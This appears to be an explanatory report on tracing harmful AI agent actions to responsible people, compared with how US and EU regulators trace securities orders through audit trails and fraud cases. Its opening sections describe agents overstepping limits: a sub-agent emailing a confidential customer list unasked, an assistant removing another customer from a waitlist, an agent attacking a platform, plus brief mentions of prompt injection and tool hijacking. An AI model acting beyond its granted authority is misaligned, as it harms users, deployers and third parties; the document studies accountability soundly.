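# Tracing harmful actions by AI agents to the people responsible

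## Why an agent's action is hard to trace to a person

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and private users now connect agents to mailboxes, payment systems, databases and web browsers. An agent with such access can leak a file, pay the wrong supplier or break into someone else's computer, and whoever suffers the harm will want to know who is responsible. Establishing this from evidence is called attribution. With agents, attribution is often slow and sometimes impossible, even when every computer involved kept a log. The causes are fairly mundane and lie in how organisations hand out passwords and keys, and in which company can see which part of the record.

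### Agents, tool calls and sub-agents

A chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent also has tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among them. The model still only produces text, so to act, it writes a structured request, such as one to send a certain message to a certain address. An ordinary program wrapped around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request.

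Each such request is a tool call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define the term broadly enough to include both looking up a phone number and wiring money, since both make an outside system do something. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

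Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, calls this "spawning" sub-agents. A sub-agent may have its own instructions, memory and credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens a program uses to access a service).

In principle, authority passes down a delegation chain. The user gives an instruction to an agent that the deployer, which in a workplace is the employer, has set up with chosen tools and credentials. The agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, which makes a tool call to a service such as an email system. Nothing further down the chain should hold more authority than the people at the top granted. But the user's instruction is usually only a sentence. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a request in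 ordinary language states a goal. It doesn't list the permitted recipients or files or give an expiry date, so the model has to infer them.

### One leaked customer list

Suppose an employee in a company's accounts department asks an agent to chase an unpaid invoice. The company set up the agent and pays a model provider for the AI model it runs on. The agent looks up the invoice in the accounting system, then starts a sub-agent with the shorter task of writing to the customer to ask for payment. The sub-agent searches the shared drive for a contact address and finds a confidential spreadsheet of all the company's customers. It then emails a reminder to someone outside the company and attaches the whole spreadsheet. The next morning, a customer on the list phones to complain.

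In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same case, an office agent that discloses something it should not have in an email. They argue that in most deployed systems nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether it broke the rules or who was responsible.

| Party | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Email service | The sending account, the time, the recipient, the attachment and the network traffic | Whether a person or an agent sent the message, what the task was, and which model provider was involved |
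| Model provider | The text that went into and came out of the model, the time, the session and the customer account | Whether the email ever went out, and anything else the agent did outside the model |
| Employer | Potentially the whole run, if its software recorded it | Whatever nobody recorded, which often includes the hand-off between agents |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the central problem as a split in information between the service an agent uses and the model provider. When someone complains about an agent's email, the email service can identify the message but not the session that produced it. The model provider has detailed logs tied to a paying account, but it runs many sessions at once and has no efficient way to find the right one from the complaint.

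The employer is better placed, because it deals with both. But its records may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not that a different agent had started the task. And when the harmful agent belongs to a stranger, the victim has no employer to ask. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face had already contained an agent's attack on its systems when linking its investigation with OpenAI's revealed where the agent came from.

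Chocron and colleagues are clear that none of this makes agents uniquely anonymous. Agents use the same accounts and networks as people, human attackers are hard to identify too, and investigators can usually solve a single case by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process. For the customer list, an afternoon of interviews and a look at the shared drive's access records might well be enough. Chocron and colleagues worry about the volume of cases, because one company may run many agents at once, each task may spawn several more, and investigators cannot rebuild every incident by hand across three or four organisations.

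### Four questions inside "who did this?"

The complaining customer asks who did this. That could mean any of the following:

1. Which software acted? Here it was the sub-agent, or more exactly one run of it, with a particular model, set of instructions and set of tools.
2. Whose credentials did it use? Perhaps the employee's own login, perhaps an account that many of the company's agents share.
3. Who instructed or deployed it? The employee gave the instruction. Someone in the IT department set up the agent and connected it to the shared drive.
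4. Who should answer for the harm? Possibly the employee, more likely the company, conceivably one of its suppliers.

Policy documents tend to group three questions together: which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, calls for a way to answer all three. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, is more detailed. It requires each record to separately identify the person who requested an action, the agent that planned it, the agent that executed it, the tool used and the authority in force at the time. These distinctions matter because if a run is recorded only as "the agent decided to send the file", nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent was following an instruction or acting on its own.

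Evidence can establish which software ran, on which credentials and at whose request, but it cannot by itself settle who should answer for the harm, which also depends on duties and on law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the legal questions of which legal person the agent acted for, whether that person had the authority and capacity to do what was done, and what rights and obligations follow. Philosophers were debating a related difficulty well before such agents were deployed. *AUDITA* (2026) credits Matthias with the observation that learning systems open a "responsibility gap" between a harm and anyone accountable for it, and connects this to the older "problem of many hands", where so many people contributed that no single one seems to be at fault. Both problems can remain even when the logs are complete, so attribution is limited to establishing the facts needed to argue about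 blame.

The word "autonomous" confuses the question of who is responsible. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, complain that people treat "the agent acted autonomously" as a final explanation. In the case of the leaked list, someone granted access to the shared drive and someone approved the deployment. Medsker and Virmani also hold that no single actor controls every link in the chain, which is true of the invoice case as well. This makes the blame harder to divide, but the people who made the choices can still be found.

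### Three stories behind the same email

The email service's record of the leak could be identical, character for character, in three quite different situations.

In one case, the user intends harm. An employee who is about to join a competitor wants to get the customer list out of the company, and words the request so that the agent will send it.

In another case, the employee wanted only a reminder, but the company that deployed the agent was careless. It had given its agents access to the entire shared drive and permission to email anyone, because that was quicker than working out what access they needed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar set-up, in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day of deployment.

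Or the instruction may have been innocent and the access defensible, and the sub-agent attached the spreadsheet without being asked, perhaps because the customer's row showed the debt. Agents already do this kind of thing in small ways. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported an Australian case in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list.

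Careless deployment and actions nobody asked for overlap, since an agent can only attach a file that someone let it read. An outsider can also steer an honest company's agent by planting an instruction in a document the agent will later open, which is called prompt injection. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional harm because they classify by the intent of whoever runs the agent. They add that this classification doesn't determine whether that operator is responsible.

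Tracing methods face more resistance when the person responsible intended the harm. A company that didn't intend the harm its agent caused has reasons to preserve the logs and help interpret them, but someone who deployed an agent to steal will remove anything that identifies them.

### The attribution gap

A service that receives a tool call normally checks whether the credential is genuine and whether it permits this kind of action. The sub-agent's email passes both checks because the token is genuine and includes permission to send mail. But a standard permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task, the recipient, the contents or the person the agent is working for. Nobody at the company authorised sending out the customer list, but the email service cannot detect that from the call.

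Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but don't trace back to any task a human authorised. They attribute much of the gap to hand-offs between agents. For example, when an employee's request involves sending an email, the main agent summarises the request and passes only part of that summary to a sub-agent. By the time the sub-agent contacts the email service, its credential may identify the running software instead of the employee. An investigator who starts from the email can then trace it only as far as that credential. The gap appears to be common. In a 2026 industry survey they cite, only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

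They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it looks legitimate. That seems right, since a service will reject a bad password and may raise an alarm, but will accept a valid one without alerting anyone. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments using the agent's trusted identity. The logs look normal, which delays detection.

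Writers use "attribution gap" for different problems. Chocron and colleagues mean the split in evidence between the service and the model provider, while *Law at the Speed of AI* uses "legal attribution gap" for cases where the law cannot establish quickly enough for whom an agent acted. The problems overlap, but solving one may not solve the other. For example, joining the email service's records to the model provider's would identify an account but not show whether anybody had authorised the task. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how organisations can bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation.

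### Whose name ends up in the log

An ordinary log records the credential the caller presented, which for decades was an adequate proxy for a person. Participants at a workshop that informed the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) observed that current logging practice is still based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action.

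Logs often record an agent's action under the account holder's name. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes how people commonly give agents their passwords, or run them on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the service may struggle to tell the agent from the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's call in a form indistinguishable from the user's own. In the invoice case, the log would show that the employee emailed the customer list at 9:14, even if the employee was in a meeting then and had never opened the file. To fix this, South prefers a credential that identifies the user and the agent separately.

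In other cases, the log names only a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most organisations give such non-human identities long-lived credentials, which developers embed in configuration files, and standing permissions that nobody reviews. If accounts, sales and the help desk all run agents on one service account, an entry under its name could have come from any of the three.

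An investigator learns even less from a bare API key, a string of characters that lets a program into a service. NIST notes that the key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. And if the employee had built the agent without telling the IT department, it would not appear in any inventory. Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents" and warn that the services they contact may have only a generic key to identify them by.

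### What a remedy would have to show

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with electronic trading, and now require firms to keep records that link an order to the customer or trader who placed it. Proposals for how deployers and services could make agents' actions similarly traceable include verifiable identities for agents and logs of what users permitted them to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to tell in November 2025 whether these would work at scale.

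Records that trace an agent's action to a person can expose users. If an agent leaks a spreadsheet of customer data while carrying out an employee's request, a record complete enough to connect the leak to the request would probably contain the request itself, and perhaps some of the customer data. A log of everything an office asks its agents to do in a year would hold enough of this material to be worth stealing.

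*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but an agent that someone runs on their own machines has no comparable issuer. No other participant can compel the owner to obtain an identity for the agent, and it can appear under a different identity at its next interaction.

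## How financial regulators trace an order to its originator

US stock exchanges deal only with their members, which are registered broker-dealers ("brokers" from here on). An ordinary investor therefore has to go through a broker, and the broker has to find out who the investor is. By contrast, an agent that someone runs on their own machine can reach a website before anyone has established whose agent it is. Order tracing depends mostly on brokers identifying their customers. The rest is elaborate record-keeping, in which every firm that handles an order has to record what it did and keep a reference that leads back to the account.

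US regulators took several decades to build this, and each system they built left out something that investigators turned out to need.

### From blue sheets to one audit trail

For a long time, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, or an exchange wanted to know who had been trading a share, it sent brokers a paper questionnaire. The forms were blue, so people called them blue sheets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how trading outgrew the paper forms in the late 1980s, and how the SEC and the exchanges replaced them with a common electronic format, the electronic blue sheet, which they still use.

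An electronic blue sheet is good evidence of identity. For a customer's trade, the broker has to supply the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, along with the price, amount and date. But the blue sheet covers only trades that went through. Someone "spoofing" a market places large buy orders, waits for other traders to push the price up in response, sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. The blue sheet would contain the sale but none of the cancelled orders, which are the evidence of manipulation.

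Regulators began to get records of orders in the 1990s. In 1996, under a settlement with the SEC, the National Association of Securities Dealers had to build a time-ordered record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares. This record became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), and the association later became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers. FINRA eventually extended OATS to all exchange-listed shares. A group of options exchanges had to build a similar system for options after their own settlement in 2000.

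OATS included cancelled orders, but if a trader used both shares and options, the records were split between different systems. To join them, investigators had to convert the records to one format and then look for fields that both systems shared. In 2016 the SEC warned that regulators might be unable to match some sources accurately, because the sources had no shared fields or the fields were too coarse. The older systems also had no single code for a customer who traded through several brokers.

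In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took until the end of September to publish their reconstruction. They concluded that an automated program had helped set off the worst of the selling. A large investor had used it to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price or time.

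The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in 2012, requiring the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of order events in listed shares and options and in shares traded off-exchange. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in phases in 2020. In July 2024, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was fully implemented.

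FINRA retired OATS in 2021. The electronic blue sheets remain in use, partly because the CAT never became the store of names and addresses its designers had planned. The CAT also leaves out futures, so investigators reconstructing another Flash Crash would still have to combine its data with separate futures records.

### One order, step by step

Suppose Dana, a private investor, has an account with a broker called Alder and wants to buy 900 shares in a small company. The names and codes in this example are invented, and the record is much simpler than a real one.

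Dana's identity enters the system when she opens the account. Anti-money-laundering rules require a US broker to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for most Americans is a Social Security number. The broker must also verify the customer's identity, for instance with a driving licence or a credit agency's records. The rest of the chain depends on how well Alder does this. If Dana lends her login to a friend, or a thief opens the account with stolen papers, regulators will trace the order to the wrong person even if every later record is accurate.

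Alder then assigns the account a Firm Designated ID, say ALD-7Q2, which it uses for that account in every report to the CAT. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, a guidance page for brokers, recommends that firms check that these IDs are not real account numbers. Someone who stole the order records could not use ALD-7Q2 to log in or to impersonate Dana on the phone.

Dana places her order. Alder doesn't trade on exchanges itself, so it passes the order to another broker, Birch, which splits it between two exchanges. Dana buys 600 shares from a seller on one exchange. There is no seller for the remaining 300 on the other, and after a few minutes she cancels that part of the order.

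| Time | Reported by | Event | Order code | Earlier code it links to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14.310 | Alder | Accepts order for 900 shares from account ALD-7Q2 | A-551 | None |
| 10:02:14.352 | Alder | Sends the order to Birch | A-551 | A-551 |
| 10:02:14.360 | Birch | Accepts the order from Alder | B-902 | A-551 |
| 10:02:14.371 | Birch | Sends 600 shares to Exchange X | B-902-1 | B-902 |
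| 10:02:14.371 | Birch | Sends 300 shares to Exchange Y | B-902-2 | B-902 |
| 10:02:14.374 | Exchange X | Executes 600 shares | X-17 | B-902-1 |
| 10:02:14.375 | Exchange Y | Accepts 300 shares, finds no seller | Y-44 | B-902-2 |
| 10:09:40.118 | Exchange Y | Cancels 300 shares at the customer's request | Y-44 | Y-44 |

Birch does not know who Dana is, and neither exchange knows about Alder's account ALD-7Q2. Each firm records only its own step and the code it received from the firm before it. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, uses those codes to link the reports, a method that the CAT's governing plan calls a "daisy chain". It then attaches a single code, the CAT-Order-ID, to every event in the chain. If Dana's order gets the ID Q-8814, a regulator who finds the 300 cancelled shares on Exchange Y can look up Q-8814 and find account ALD-7Q2.

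The same method has to work when a broker merges orders. Birch might add Dana's 900 shares to other customers' orders and send the exchange a single order for 20,000 shares. The SEC's definition of the CAT-Order-ID therefore covers every order that results from merging or splitting the original.

In the case of the leaked customer list, the main agent gave its sub-agent a task but no reference to the employee's request, so the email service could not record anything that led back to that request. The brokers carry such a reference because the rules require it and because they have all agreed where in the report to put it.

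### Clocks, corrections and deadlines

Timestamps alone can't reliably show the sequence of events, because FINRA allows a firm's clock to drift by up to 50 milliseconds. If Alder's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and Birch's runs 50 milliseconds slow, both are within the limit, but they differ by a tenth of a second. In the table above, Birch would then appear to accept Dana's order before Alder had received it. The codes still show the correct sequence, because B-902 links back to A-551 whatever the clocks show. Timestamps matter more for comparing orders that have no link between them, such as those of two traders who may have been reacting to each other.

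Regulators do not see any of this in real time. According to the SEC, firms must report their events by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the day after the trade, and FINRA CAT must tell them about errors by noon that day. Regulators must have the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade. Firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on the third day, and the corrected, linked records must be ready by 8 a.m. on the sixth.

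FINRA CAT used to produce a provisional version of the linked record on the day after the trade. In March 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) approved cost-saving measures, including a proposal to deliver this provisional version only when the SEC asks for it. The CAT helps regulators find out afterwards who did something. A rule described below makes brokers responsible for stopping bad orders.

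The chain also has gaps. According to the March order, FINRA CAT no longer has to link the quotes of options market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, producing an enormous number of messages. Traders' spoken announcements on exchange floors are exempt from reporting until July 2030. Other gaps are mistakes. FINRA lists brokers that failed to report some new orders, routes or executions, missed the correction deadline, or left wrong data in place because the system had not flagged it. Some did not properly supervise outside companies that reported on their behalf. If Birch forgot to report receiving Dana's order, FINRA CAT would have two unconnected parts of the order's history and no sure way to join them.

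FINRA suggests that brokers compare a sample of their reports with their own order books, check the error portal every day even when the error rate is low, and maintain a map of which internal record corresponds to which CAT field. A broker that does none of this may still pass the automatic checks, because a correctly formatted report can contain wrong information.

### One customer, several brokers

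The order code Q-8814 leads to one of Dana's accounts, ALD-7Q2. But Dana also has an account with a different broker, Cedar, which reports it as CED-033, and nothing in the two codes suggests that they belong to the same person. Before the CAT, an investor could hide a large position by spreading it over five brokers, because regulators had no easy way to add up the holdings.

An obvious solution is to put Dana's Social Security number on every order, and the plan of 2016 did call for brokers to report these numbers. Market participants and the exchanges themselves objected to having them in one database, and in 2020 the SEC accepted an alternative. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) of January 2026 made it a permanent part of the plan. It works in two stages:

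1. Alder runs Dana's Social Security number through a fixed formula. The result is a "transformed identifier", or TID, say 9f3c. Alder sends the TID to the CAT, separately from its other information about customers and accounts, and never sends the number itself.
2. A separate part of the CAT, the CCID Subsystem, transforms the TID again. The result is Dana's CAT Customer ID, or CCID, say K-4177.

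Written as functions, TID = *f*(tax number) and CCID = *g*(TID). Cedar applies the same *f* to the same Social Security number, so it also sends 9f3c, which the subsystem again converts to K-4177. Dana's two accounts now share a code without the brokers exchanging any information.

The CCID is a pseudonymous identifier. It stands for one person, but only someone who holds the right table can match it to a name. The CAT's designers spread Dana's information over several places, so that nobody should be able to get all of it from one of them:

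| Place | What it holds about Dana |
|---|---|
| Alder | Name, address, Social Security number, real account number, ALD-7Q2, 9f3c |
| CCID Subsystem | 9f3c and K-4177 |
| Reference database | K-4177, ALD-7Q2 and CED-033 |
| Transaction database | Order events marked with an account code and K-4177 |

Alder never learns that its customer Dana is K-4177. If it did, an employee who got hold of some CAT data could look up what Dana was doing at Cedar.

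The second stage is needed because the TID only weakly disguises a Social Security number. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out to the SEC that anyone who knows the formula can apply it to all of them and make a table of the results. They could then look up 9f3c and find Dana's Social Security number. Attaching the TID to every order would therefore be unwise, so orders carry the CCID instead. The TID stays in the subsystem, where a small group of approved staff can get temporary access to fix operational problems.

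The Forum wanted the CAT to delete the TIDs once it had produced the customer codes. The exchanges replied that the system still needs the TIDs. When Cedar reports 9f3c, the subsystem must check whether that value already has a code. Otherwise it would give Dana a new code each time, and her accounts would no longer be linked. The SEC sided with the exchanges. That seems like the right design, though it means the scheme relies on keeping the subsystem closed as well as on the mathematics.

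The code is less reliable for foreigners. A French customer has no Social Security number and might show a passport to one broker and an identity card to another, which would produce two TIDs and therefore two CCIDs. The SEC acknowledges that this may make it harder for regulators to see the full extent of such a person's trading.

### Asking for the name

Suppose the company whose shares Dana bought announces the next day that a competitor is taking it over. The price jumps, and an investigator wants to know whether anyone bought on inside information. The investigator searches the CAT for purchases shortly before the announcement and finds one by K-4177. A query for that code then brings up everything the customer did through any broker, without revealing who the customer is. It shows that K-4177 also bought options on the company through Cedar, twenty minutes after buying the shares through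 Alder.

Until recently, the CAT held names, addresses and years of birth in a database separate from the orders. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting these details for Americans with a tax number, and the January 2026 order extended the exemption to foreigners and companies. It also required the CAT's operators to delete the details already collected. The SEC made these changes mainly for privacy and security reasons.

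The investigator therefore has to ask Alder for the customer's name, quoting ALD-7Q2, the account code that the reference database links to K-4177. An investigator who already has a suspect's Social Security number, perhaps from another case, can also search in the other direction by entering the number in the query tool to get the CCID.

The weak point is how regulators request a customer's details. According to the Financial Information Forum, electronic blue sheets contain neither Firm Designated IDs nor CCIDs, so a regulator can't use them to connect CAT records with those details. Regulators have to request the details manually, for example by emailing the broker. The SEC has urged the exchanges to work with brokers on an automated system in which a regulator submits account codes and gets back only the details it needs.

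Some companies can also be identified by a legal entity identifier (LEI), an international code that leads to the company's name. The CAT still collects the LEI of any customer that has one, but of about 4.2 million US legal entities in the CAT, fewer than 38,000 (under 1%) had one. For the rest, the investigator has to ask the broker, as with Dana.

The SEC notes that the March 2026 changes permit the CAT's operators to delete data older than three years, so an investigator who waits longer than that may find the records gone.

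*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over the CAT from the exchanges and FINRA. Under a new Rule 17a-26, brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it designates. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, while clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports would have to stay within one second. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, investigators would still trace orders in much the same way.

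### Who is named when software decides

Dana chose her shares herself, but programs choose much of what is traded, and most were doing so long before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account. Regulators have had to decide whose name to record on those orders.

The CAT defines a customer as the account holder and anyone else from whom the broker is authorised to accept instructions for the account. In both cases, the customer is a person or a company. A program that trades for a hedge fund is neither, so its orders carry the fund's code.

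Large traders must also register with the SEC, which issues them an identification number that they have to give to every broker they use. A large trader is anyone whose trades in listed securities reach two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The threshold is the same whether a human or a program makes the decisions.

The European Union goes further and requires firms to record which algorithm was involved. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets out the report that an investment firm sends its national regulator about each completed transaction by the end of the following working day. In the original version, the report had separate fields for the buyer, for anyone who decided on the buyer's behalf, and for the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision or controlled its execution. Delegated Regulation 2017/580 covers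 the records of orders, including unexecuted ones, that trading venues keep and hand over on request. Both regulations have applied since January 2018, and the EU's markets authority, ESMA, consulted in 2024 on revising them.

Here is how a firm would fill them in for four purchases:

| What happened | Buyer | Decision-maker for the buyer | Investment decision within the firm | Execution within the firm |
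|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana picks the share and the firm's routing program picks the venue | Dana | Empty | Empty | Routing program |
| Dana's brother picks it under a power of attorney | Dana | Her brother | Empty | Routing program |
| The firm manages Dana's money and its portfolio program picks the share | Dana | The firm | Portfolio program | Routing program |
| A trader at the firm buys for the firm's own account by hand | The firm | Empty | The trader | The trader |

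The identifier a firm assigns to an algorithm must be unique to one set of code or trading strategy. The firm must use it consistently and may not reuse it for anything else. The identifier has no meaning outside the firm, so a regulator who sees it has to ask the firm what the program was and who was in charge of it, and the firm cannot answer that the program was responsible.

Unlike US reports, EU transaction reports identify a private buyer by a national identifier, such as a tax or passport number, so the regulator doesn't have to ask the broker who the buyer is. Many venues let firms put a short code in the order message and supply the matching identifier separately. This keeps the identifier out of the trading systems, but the venue still holds it.

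US futures exchanges take a third approach and identify whoever operates the software. CME Group, the largest of them, requires an operator ID in each electronic order, and another field marks whether the order was manual or automated. Traders who enter orders by hand must use their own IDs. For an automated system, the ID stands for the person or team that runs it, so the exchange can contact them if the system malfunctions.

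### The broker answers for what it lets through

Tracing is less urgent if someone has already checked the order. In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. It ended a practice known as naked access, in which some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks in between. A broker that has access to an exchange, or gives customers access through its own, must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. It must also restrict trading to people and accounts it has approved in advance. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks and can't leave them to the client.

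In the Knight Capital case, the SEC held a broker responsible for orders that nobody there had intended. In late July 2012, Knight, one of the largest US brokers, installed new code on its order router in stages but missed one server. When trading opened on 1 August, incoming orders triggered old code on that server. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. In 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million, in the first case brought under the SEC's market access rule. The SEC didn't have to show that anyone had intended the orders, only that Knight's controls had been inadequate.

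Attribution is easier in financial markets because orders reach an exchange through regulated brokers. Even if an investigator can trace a bad order only as far as the broker, that firm has to explain itself and can lose its licence. AI agents have no close counterpart to this arrangement. An email service that receives a leaked spreadsheet, for example, can't count on tracing it to a regulated firm.

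### Orders from a customer's AI agent

Now suppose Dana connects an AI agent to her account at Alder, tells it to "keep my savings growing", and goes to work. The agent buys 900 shares.

As the CAT's rules are worded, the record would be the same whether Dana or the agent placed the order. The order comes from account ALD-7Q2 in both cases, so it carries that code and K-4177. The agent does not meet the definition of a customer because it is not a person from whom Alder could be authorised to accept instructions.

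The EU fields would not reveal the agent either. They can record an algorithm, but only one inside the investment firm, and Dana's agent runs on her laptop. The report would name Dana as the buyer and leave the field for the investment decision empty, as in the top row of the table. If a company instead ran the agent and had Dana's authority to manage the account, that company would belong in the decision-maker field. In the US, the company would be a person authorised to give instructions, and probably also an investment adviser with legal duties of its own.

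Regulators have mostly addressed AI that financial firms use themselves. In June 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules are technology-neutral and still apply when they use generative AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned them that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, or reason through so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. ESMA said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

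None of these statements makes a customer's agent a separate party. Alder must apply the same pre-trade checks to the agent's orders as to Dana's. If the agent tries to buy 900,000 shares instead of 900, the market access rule requires whichever broker gives the order access to the exchange to stop it. This is probably adequate for regulation. The investigator in the takeover case wants to know who stood to gain, and that is Dana whether Dana or the agent placed the order.

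Order tracing is less useful if Dana complains that she never wanted the shares. Alder's records may help a little, since a broker can usually distinguish an order placed in its phone app from one sent through a programming interface, unless Dana gave the agent her password. But tracing starts when the broker accepts the order, so it doesn't cover what Dana asked for or how the agent got from there to 900 shares in a small company. That information would have to come from the agent's own log.

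## What order tracing has caught, what it costs and why names were removed

Brokers have been reporting to the CAT since 2020, and the SEC has credited it in several fraud cases. The defendants in two of them have pleaded guilty, and the court papers show fairly clearly what the trading data contributed and what investigators had to find elsewhere.

### A retired trader who almost never lost

Lawrence Billimek worked for a large asset manager, where he passed the firm's orders to brokers. The orders were often big enough to move share prices. From September 2016 he told Alan Williams, a retired trader in Oregon, what the firm's funds were going to buy or sell. Williams bought shares just before the funds did, waited for their buying to push up the price, and sold. Traders call this front-running. The scheme went on for almost six years and made at least $47 million.

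When the SEC (2022) announced the charges, it said its staff had used the CAT to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he profited. ThinkAdvisor's *Retiree Gets Jail for 47M Insider Trading Scheme* (2025) describes the prosecution as one of the first criminal cases to be based on CAT data.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) reconstructs part of one morning, 8 July 2022, when Williams was trading shares in a drinks company:

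| Time | Event | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58–9:59 | Williams and a prepaid phone exchange texts | Phone |
| 10:00–10:32 | Williams buys 69,000 shares | Trading |
| 10:19–10:33 | More texts | Phone |
| 10:35–10:43 | The funds buy at least 64,343 shares | Trading |
| 10:43 | More texts | Phone |
| 10:43 | Williams sells his 69,000 shares | Trading |

He did the same thing twice more that day and made about $169,900 in all.

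Each of these purchases would have looked ordinary without the funds' orders for comparison, so an investigator needs both customers' trades, timed to the minute. The SEC counted 1,697 occasions on which Williams opened a position before the funds traded the same share in the same direction, then closed it after they traded, all on the same day. Of his trades that overlapped with the funds', 97% made a profit, weighted by the money he put in. Before the scheme began, his monthly figure had ranged from under 20% to over 70%. The SEC put the odds of so much overlap arising by chance at less than one in a trillion.

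None of this leads to Billimek, because he placed no orders in Williams's accounts. Investigators needed phone and bank records to connect him to the scheme. Someone set up the first prepaid phone's account on about 30 August 2016, just before the scheme started, and over five months the phone sent 1,460 of its 1,465 texts to Williams. A Google account associated with Billimek searched for the phone's network 22 times. A second prepaid phone, which replaced the first in April 2022, was regularly in about the same place as Billimek's own mobile. Williams also transferred at least $540,000 to Billimek's bank account.

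Williams would have been easy to identify without an audit trail, since one of his two accounts was in his own name and the other belonged to his trust. The CAT was probably most useful for noticing the pattern, but it can't have been the only source even for that, because the scheme began about four years before brokers started reporting to it.

Both men pleaded guilty in 2023. Billimek was sentenced to nearly six years, and Williams, who had cooperated against him, was jailed in April 2025.

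### Two employees who read the news early

Justin Chen and Jun Zhen worked for a company that submits other companies' official announcements to the SEC, and their jobs included reviewing the drafts. In the first half of 2025 they used what they read to trade in 13 companies. *Employee of Securities Filing Agent Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, gives an example. On 20 May they bought about 186,275 shares in SigmaTron, an electronics manufacturer. The next morning SigmaTron announced that it was being taken over at 134% above its last share price. They sold about half an hour later and made roughly $290,000.

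The investigation began in the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, which used CAT data to analyse the two men's trading (SEC, 2025). Prosecutors charged them on 28 June 2025, within weeks of their last trades, which is fast for insider trading. Investigators were still calculating the profit. *Two Workers at Filing Agent to SEC Edgar Get Insider Charges* (Hurtado, 2025) reported an alleged profit of $1 million. By August the SEC's figure was over $2 million, and the prosecutors' final figure was at least $2.38 million. Chen was sentenced to 27 months in prison in 2026, and Zhen has also pleaded guilty.

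Order data can show that two people keep buying shares just before good news. To explain how they knew, the investigators had to find out that both worked for the company filing the news. An electronic blue sheet lists a customer's employer, so it could have supplied part of that explanation, but the CAT was unlikely to supply any of it.

The SEC has also credited the CAT in a spoofing case against a Florida trader, Zachary Stevenson. All of these accounts come from the SEC, which wanted the database built, and we can't tell from a press release whether older records would have been enough.

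### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants the SEC to abolish the CAT, thinks the offenders caught with it would have been caught without it. It points out that regulators reconstructed the Flash Crash before the CAT existed, and says they caught the people responsible using the data available at the time. But Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the reconstruction took months because regulators lacked the tools and data.

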